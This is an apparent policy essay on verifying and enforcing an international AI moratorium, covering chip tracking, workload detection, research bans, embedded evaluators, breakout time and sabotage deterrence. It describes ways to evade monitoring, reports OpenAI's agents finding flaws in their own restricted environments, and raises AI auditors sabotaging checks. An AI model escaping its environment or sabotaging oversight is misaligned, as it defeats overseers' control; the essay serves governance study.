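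In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote use is a separate problem from smuggling, because the chips may be in their recorded locations. An agreement would need cloud companies to report who rents large amounts of computing power, as well as where the chips are.

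Governments may hide chips too. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that a state expecting a moratorium might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let anyone count those in its military data centres. Even an honest government would struggle to prove that a closed military site contained no large cluster.

### Finding hidden data centres

Large data centres are hard to disguise because they need a lot of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below.

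Smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful at this scale, because the world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many other businesses use as much power as the smaller ones.

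Satellites would therefore work quite well for enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since any site too small to detect would need at least about eight years to reach it. They would be of little use for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in a month. These estimates also hold only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

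People may notice what satellites miss. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting an illegal project, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

With 20 people, the chance that someone reports the project falls to 18%. The real chance is probably lower in both cases, because a government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them. Automation would lower it further by shrinking the team. Baker and colleagues suggest offering rewards for reporting and giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, so that an employer cannot tell who has reported something. Inspectors would ask only about possible violations, to protect companies' secrets.

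National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. But they may be unwilling to reveal how they know something, and other countries may not believe them. Nuclear inspectors have still often learned of violations from intelligence agencies.

### Inspecting declared sites

At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the records and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start doing this immediately. Inspectors would see the building's layout and equipment but would not need to see any code.

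Inspectors who only count servers can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work and to verify the identity of everyone who shows them round. Video tours cost less, but a dishonest owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

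Chips could also help to prove their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A chip in Beijing could not reply to a server in Singapore quickly enough to pass as a local one.

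The check reveals only a rough location and works only when the chip is switched on, so it misses chips in warehouses or in transit. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce the check within about a year and rate it highly effective for export controls. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first, because they are considering evasion by governments, and a government with a skilled hardware laboratory is much more likely than a smuggler to extract a key.

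### Re-running samples of training

Knowing a chip's location does not show what it is being used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the main approach to checking this. Each chip would copy the part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and record a hash of the copy (a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it). The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.

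Inspectors would examine a random selection of chips and ask the developer for training transcripts that account for the fingerprints. They would then repeat short stretches of the training and check that the results nearly match, since repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run. The copies of the model have to be made at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand.

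Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them to train for 30 days past the legal limit. Each of the 1,000 has about a 95% chance of making at least one copy in that time, so a chip chosen at random from the whole company has a 0.95% chance of holding evidence. The chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one with evidence is

1 − (1 − 0.0095)^n

Inspectors need to check about 240 chips a month to have a 90% chance of detecting the training run. If the chips were ten times as fast, the company would need only 100 for the same run, and inspectors would have to check about 2,400 a month.

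Shavit estimated that some 230 inspectors could catch any training run of about 10^25 FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors for nuclear sites in 2021. If the other assumptions stay the same, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP across 20 million chips would take about 4,600 inspectors. That would be a large inspectorate, but its cost would be small compared with the size of the industry.

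A serious gap in the method is that a developer might be able to forge a transcript for training it never did. Researchers have proposed tests for such forgeries but no complete solution. Many older chips also lack the security features that the fingerprints require, and Shavit noted that these chips would limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect.

Companies will not hand rivals their code, data and model weights, so Baker and colleagues propose doing the re-runs in a neutral data centre. The inspecting side would supply and secure the chips, while the developer's side would control what left the building, ideally only a short verdict. Nobody has yet built such a centre for rival states.

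Inspectors must also check that the developer has not left work out of its declarations. They can compare the total declared computing with an estimate of what the chips could have done, based on power meters and other sensors. In a month, 100,000 H100s do about 10^26 FLOP. If the estimate is out by 5%, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP could go unnoticed, which is five times the MIRI limit but only 0.5% of 10^27.

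### Telling training from inference

Inspections could reveal less about a company's work if inspectors only had to confirm that its chips were serving users and not training models. The two use electricity in different patterns because training repeatedly stops to update the model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of an Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

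Researchers also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. A detector prepared for other disguises caught at least 99% of the training in three of them. It did much worse against the fourth, but adding a test for the moment when the model updates raised detection to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that uses the chip's own readings instead of an outside sensor. The method was 98% accurate across nine types of chip. It would be cheaper than a sensor because the readings already exist, but a dishonest owner could falsify them. When training was disguised in one of the ways tested, detection fell to 43%.

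*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes software that monitors the current supplied to a GPU. It learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, so inspectors did not have to anticipate every way of disguising training. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

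These results are impressive for such a new field, but they come from single chips, and Kimpson used a tiny model with 168 million parameters. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could reduce that number by looking for alarms that occur on many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips, but nobody has shown how well that works. Kimpson also found that an owner who secretly trained a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work could leave the detector unable to spot training, without setting off any alarm.

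Power readings can also reveal some confidential information. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research that worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, since much of it is inference.

### Limits on links between chips

An agreement could make large training runs impractical by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The group could send text to users but could not easily join a larger training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

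If several groups train a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange two bytes per parameter after every step, each exchange involves 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries one megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than two days, and 10,000 steps would take over 60 years. The same link could carry 100,000 tokens of text a second, since they come to less than a megabyte.

However, researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. If they cut the traffic a thousandfold, those 10,000 exchanges would take 23 days. The limit also doesn't restrict training inside one group, and 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months. Slow links would therefore work much better for an agreement with a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP than for the MIRI draft.

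The same progress could undermine any rule that exempts small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, just over 1,000 chips in total, would cost about $32 million at 2025 prices. If they could work together perfectly, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and none would be large enough to require registration. At a tenth of that efficiency, they would take just under ten months.

Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread their training out in this way once an agreement makes large data centres too conspicuous, so they prefer to track chips rather than buildings. Barnett suggests lowering the size threshold for exempt clusters, limiting their memory, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between them. Each would help, but a lower threshold would bring more universities and small businesses under inspection, and a skilled cheat might disguise the traffic.

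### Tamper-resistant devices

Devices on or beside a chip could in principle check it continuously without a permanent team of inspectors. Many chips already have secure boot, which allows them to start only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

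Baker and colleagues doubt that the security built into current AI chips would withstand a determined state. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security technologies. Manufacturers cannot repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A separate device is easier to make secure and to add to existing chips. It could sit between a chip and the network, compare the chip's activity with the owner's declaration, and disable the chip if anyone opened the case. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both sides would have to examine the design for hidden spying functions and then make and install possibly millions of copies. A device that can disable a chip also gives power to whoever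 controls it, a danger that a later section discusses.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the main connection between a cluster and the outside world instead of each chip. Inspectors would need far fewer devices, but they would see only what enters and leaves the cluster.

AI may weaken all these devices. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in their own restricted environments within days, so engineers should expect governments to use similar agents against monitoring equipment. Engineers can also use such agents to find and fix flaws in the equipment first.

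### Disagreement over readiness

The methods differ greatly in how soon governments could use them and in how much they reveal.

| Method | Detects or prevents | Misses | Secrets exposed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Sites above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites | Location, electricity use | Now |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips | Undeclared sites, software | Layout and equipment | Now, with enough staff |
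| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know or agencies intercept | Small, loyal or automated teams | Whatever people reveal | Now, with uncertain reliability |
| Location checks | Chips moved far away | Chips switched off, stolen keys | Rough location | About a year against smugglers; disputed against states |
| Limits on links | Large runs across groups of chips | Runs inside one group, low-traffic training | Almost none | Small changes to existing equipment |
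| Re-running samples | False accounts of training | Good forgeries, undeclared work | Code, data and weights, unless a neutral site protects them | Needs research and neutral sites |
| Power sensors | Training disguised as other work | Corrupted reference recordings | Some of a model's structure | Tested on single chips |
| Tamper-resistant devices | Most of what a chip does | Attacks on flaws in the device | Little, if the design is sound | Two years or more |

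Experts disagree sharply about whether an agreement could be verified today. The MIRI draft presents its plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, and Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think that governments could already control new chips and declared sites. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get round most of the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes ordinary inspections as ready but cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

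Much of this disagreement is about how intrusive governments would let inspectors be. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, and a year later Scher co-wrote the MIRI draft. The two positions are compatible because the draft relies on inspectors with constant physical access to the chips, which can make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues are looking for methods that rival states could accept without exposing their most valuable secrets, and those methods are much less mature.

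The MIRI draft's last resort is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot clear. This is the most reliable check on a declared site and needs no new technology, but it would do nothing about chips that inspectors have not found.

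## Checking limits on research and algorithms

Even perfect monitoring of chips would become less useful as algorithms improved. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take

10^24 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23

in two years' time. At an H100's usual working rate, finishing that training in 29 days takes 1,000 chips now and would take 111 then. Two years later it would take 12, fewer than the 16 that owners could keep unregistered under the MIRI draft. The parties would therefore need a way to check the draft's ban on research too.

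### How fast algorithms improve

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the compute required for a given performance fell by a factor of two to six each year. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which rates models on a common scale of capability, finds a factor of about six, or about nine (with a range of 3 to 40) among only the most efficient models of each period. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

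| Yearly fall in compute | FLOP required after two years | Years until 16 H100s could train it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.9 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.3 |
| 9× | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.9 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.0 |

Hidden projects might not benefit fully from this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past decade's gains to changes that help large training runs more than small ones. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching from an older type of network to the transformer cut the compute required by a factor of 352, far more than the factor of 7.2 cited in the MIRI draft. A better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed 2.6. But 16 H100s can do that much computation in 24 days, so a cluster too small to require registration is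 already big enough for gains of that size. The study also covers only pretraining, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

AI systems now do a growing share of this research. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

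METR measured capability, which also depends on compute and data, so its result does not translate directly into a rate of algorithmic progress. If the same doubling applied to algorithms, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. The model in the example would then take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after two years instead of 1.1 × 10^23.

### Whom inspectors would watch

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 measures that could help countries check compliance with a research ban. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek that generally obeys the law, and academics with few resources but strong convictions. Inspectors would focus on people and organisations whose lawful work resembles the banned research, or who have the skills and equipment to do it. An AI company could keep serving its existing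 models, but under observation.

Inspectors would have two advantages. First, few people can advance the frontier. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Second, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, an ambitious project eventually needs a cluster large enough to attract attention.

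The first tests of a new algorithm can require very little compute, however. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Eight H100s can perform this computation in less than four days, and Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable. Scher is therefore uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

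| Target | Number of measures | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | Little equipment to find |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software, advance registration of research plans | Staff may do banned work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of new training methods, filters on how people use models, lists of approved models | No information about undeclared chips |
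| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights and algorithms, limits on models that can do AI research | Delays violators without exposing them |

To detect secret projects, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also get search warrants from an international judge accepted by the host country, which would guard against both lenient self-policing and foreign overreach.

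At declared companies, an AI system could read all the code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had shown the system everything, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the checks.

The most useful check may be to review training runs on declared clusters for new methods. Someone who discovers a better algorithm on a few hidden chips will want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could notice it in the code even if they never find the hidden chips. This check fails if the violator has enough hidden chips for the full training run or saves the discovery until the moratorium ends.

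Screening people is much less precise. Scher suggests research into lie detection but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable. Suppose 20 out of 20,000 researchers are cheating, and a test catches 80% of cheats but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 cheats and about 2,000 honest researchers. Inspectors could use such a test only to decide whom to question further, and a repressive government could use it as a pretext to harass anyone it liked.

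A ban would also discourage people from trying. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink at 10% effort to

3^0.1 ≈ 1.12

or 12% a year. Sixteen H100s would then need about 37 years, instead of 3.7, to catch up with today's 10^24 FLOP. Progress would probably fall by less than that, because the remaining researchers could pursue the best ideas first. And prison does not deter AI systems. Once they can do most of the research, Scher warns, a secret project will need only chips, and the scarcity of human experts will no longer help inspectors.

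### Changes that governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips or new production | Methods of defeating chip monitoring |
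| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training across many small sites; failure of research bans | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build a successor that could. Training such a model is the central danger in this account, since eight of the other 14 developments can lead directly to it. Once the model exists, a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it, so inspectors would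 have to monitor every cluster able to run the model.

That definition may already cover some existing models. If AI assistance explains most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, its models are arguably helping substantially to develop their successors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Both findings strengthen the case for a moratorium that covers inference from the start.

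Barnett concedes that nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could object that the same reasoning would justify urgency at any date, whatever the evidence. Barnett's reasoning is a good argument for fairly modest precautions, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. A halt would need a stronger justification, and Barnett presents these precautions as a way to keep a halt possible.

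### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to try resident auditors, one of Scher's measures, on a voluntary basis. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would also need to see work in progress, because a violator might never release the result.

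In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

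| Evaluator | What it may examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with six staff in Anthropic's offices | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto reports |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including intermediate models and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, with six staff for four months | Redactions; nothing from employee conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
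| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Altman had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its pilot does not provide this, because OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request to see more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team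 must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which would discourage most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

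Redaction has already limited what the public can learn. METR freely gave its broad conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger from AI agents inside four companies, was redacted much less, probably because evidence about how quickly a company improves its models tends to reveal how it does so. A moratorium would strengthen the case for such redactions, since a research ban is partly meant to stop those methods from spreading.

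Access still let METR catch something the public could not. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

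A rival government could not rely on these arrangements as they stand. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers. Amodei wants legislation on embedded evaluators, which could make their access harder to revoke, but China would still have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies or officials. Transluce's silence about internal models would be an especially serious gap, because a developer that broke a moratorium would probably keep the new model to itself.

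Under another of Transluce's terms, its complete, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An international agreement could send such findings to its inspectors instead, under strict secrecy, and publish only the verdict. The inspectors would also need the right to choose what they examined. Even then, their measurements could be too imprecise to detect a violation. If an agreement allowed AI to accelerate research by no more than 1.5 times, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would be consistent with both compliance and a large violation.

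### Objections to restricting research

Research is partly speech, so a ban on publishing or teaching algorithms would face a serious legal challenge in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But American law does restrict some technical information. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon designs as classified from the moment anyone creates them, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government block publication of certain patent applications. Scher cites both as precedents.

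In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to get a judge to temporarily block *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. So the courts may tolerate some censorship of dangerous knowledge, but the censorship may not work for long. A ban on running experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on describing them, much as a state can forbid people to make explosives without banning chemistry books. But it would be weaker than the MIRI draft, because researchers could keep sharing ideas for others to test in secret.

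A research ban can be useful even though known ideas can't be withdrawn, provided that it slows new discoveries and the compute limit already accounts for widely known methods. Scher acknowledges that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect. Companies could secure their unpublished methods, which Scher thinks might put a secret project several months behind the frontier. Each leak would be permanent, so the parties might have to lower the compute limit afterwards.

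Separating safety research from capability research is harder. To make models do what people want, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model with 175 billion parameters. The method made models both better behaved and much more useful. Goodfire's work at OpenAI also serves both purposes, since its researchers look for alignment problems and help debug training.

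A strict research ban could therefore block useful safety work, although the draft's category of controlled research would let some of it continue. Inspectors could review each plan in advance, allow safety experiments on existing models, and require researchers to report any unexpected gain in efficiency to a secure office. Scher warns that the later effects of research are hard to predict, so reviewers would block some harmless projects and approve some dangerous ones. The secure office would also accumulate forbidden improvements, which would shorten the breakout time of any government that obtained them.

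A ban might also push research into secret state projects, where outsiders would have even less influence over safety. Barnett notes that classified research could be as hard to inspect as military data centres. One reply is that there are so few top researchers that others would notice if they disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But under a research ban all the experts would stop publishing, so a lack of papers would no longer reveal a secret project.

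Governments could reduce the risk by offering AI researchers other work, as Western countries did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. They could also track where the AI researchers went. Neither precaution would reveal a project that relied mainly on copies of an existing model.

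## Responding to violations and to states that stay out

If inspectors did uncover a secret project, someone would still have to stop it. People usually call this enforcement, but the word covers four separate tasks:

- deciding whether a party has broken the agreement
- making violations unprofitable, so that few parties attempt them
- stopping a prohibited project before it succeeds
- keeping countries outside the agreement from becoming havens for banned work

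A measure can do one of these well and fail at another. Severe sanctions, for example, might make cheating a bad bet overall but would not stop a training run that finished before they took effect.

### Breakout time

The others can stop a party that abandons the agreement only if they act before it finishes the prohibited activity:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

If the states enforcing a moratorium respond too slowly, the violator will already have what it wanted, and they will have to bargain with or fight a stronger opponent. The table shows how long a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take, assuming, as the MIRI draft does, that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed.

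| H100-equivalents used together | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 4 months |
| 1 million | 12 days |
| 10 million | 28 hours |

Under the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, inspectors can enter the site within 24 hours of an order from the Executive Council. The process can take six days even if the council decides immediately. By then, a violator with 100,000 chips would still be almost four months from finishing its training run, one with a million would be halfway through, and one with ten million would have finished before its explanation was due.

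Scher and colleagues concede that the five-day limit may need to be shorter, although the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Their proposal also lets parties act immediately in an emergency. But a government that has only hours to decide is more likely to attack on poor evidence, so lengthening breakout time is safer than relying on a faster response. Smaller stocks of chips and slower links between chips would both give diplomats more time to try measures milder than force.

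The table gives the time for one large training run. Nobody can estimate the time needed to build superintelligence. A violator might need several generations of models, or it might need much less compute than expected if it had secretly improved its algorithms. Nuclear negotiators have an easier job, since physicists can calculate how quickly a given number of centrifuges will produce enough uranium for a bomb.

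### The ladder of responses

The draft provides for responses of increasing severity.

| Response | Who decides | Evidence required | If the United States or China is the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party | A concern | It must answer, but may lie |
| Inspection on demand | Executive Council, by consensus | Credible information | It can veto the inspection |
| Extra monitoring or loss of chips | Executive Council, by consensus | A finding that the party broke the agreement | It can veto the finding |
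| Sanctions | The council can call for them, and any state can impose its own | A finding by the council, or a government's own judgement | It can veto UN sanctions, but not those that other states impose themselves |
| Sabotage or military force | Any party, with a review by the council afterwards | Credible evidence of prohibited work towards superintelligence, under way or imminent | An attack could start a nuclear war |

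Consultation takes little effort and can clear up misunderstandings. If a data centre's electricity use suddenly doubled, the host government could explain that the operator had added servers for an existing service and invite inspectors to check.

Inspections on demand would be more intrusive. Until the inspectors arrived, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the accused and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors. The inspections would be much better at finding hidden chips than hidden models, because a day's wait is too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed but long enough to delete a model or send a copy elsewhere.

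A party that had broken the agreement could lose its chips, but someone would have to take them away. The draft suggests that the council might be able to switch chips off remotely. Since the council works by consensus, it could not use that power against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options that they leave out of the draft:

- switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters
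- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences
- placing important data centres in other countries, which could seize them

Licences deal best with the veto, because the chips stop working unless other countries renew them, so the accused state has no decision to block. But a rival could refuse to renew them during an unrelated dispute, and hospitals and businesses might depend on those chips. Engineers also have not yet built a lock that would withstand attack by a determined state's laboratory.

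Sanctions are the usual response when a great power commits the violation. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Other countries then imposed their own sanctions and froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, but the war went on for years. Sanctions on China or the United States would hurt the countries imposing them much more than the sanctions on Russia did, because both are far larger trading partners.

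The draft treats sabotage and military force as a last resort. A party that attacked an AI project would have to state publicly what its targets were and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties, including the one attacked, would have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack that met these conditions. A nuclear-armed government is unlikely to keep that promise while under missile attack.

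A country outside the agreement would not have made such a promise. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, but training a model is not an armed attack. Israel also claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

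If the United States or China broke a moratorium, the most credible penalty would probably be that the other resumed development too. Neither country would need a vote, or proof that would satisfy a court, to do this. The threat works best when inspectors catch cheating before the violator has gained much of a lead. Its main weakness is that carrying it out would end the moratorium, possibly over a false alarm.

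### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of sabotage might restrain AI development even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it reached superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the AI, or keep control and dominate everyone else, and either would threaten the state's survival. Since every government can foresee this sabotage, none should expect to finish such a project, and the result is a standoff.

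A saboteur could begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run so that the model performed worse than its developer expected. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff is already the default because large data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers might still get in.

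The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker terribly, whereas sabotage mainly takes away the prize. Suppose that superintelligence is worth G to a government, that trying to build it costs c, and that rivals would stop the project with probability m. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − m) × G > c

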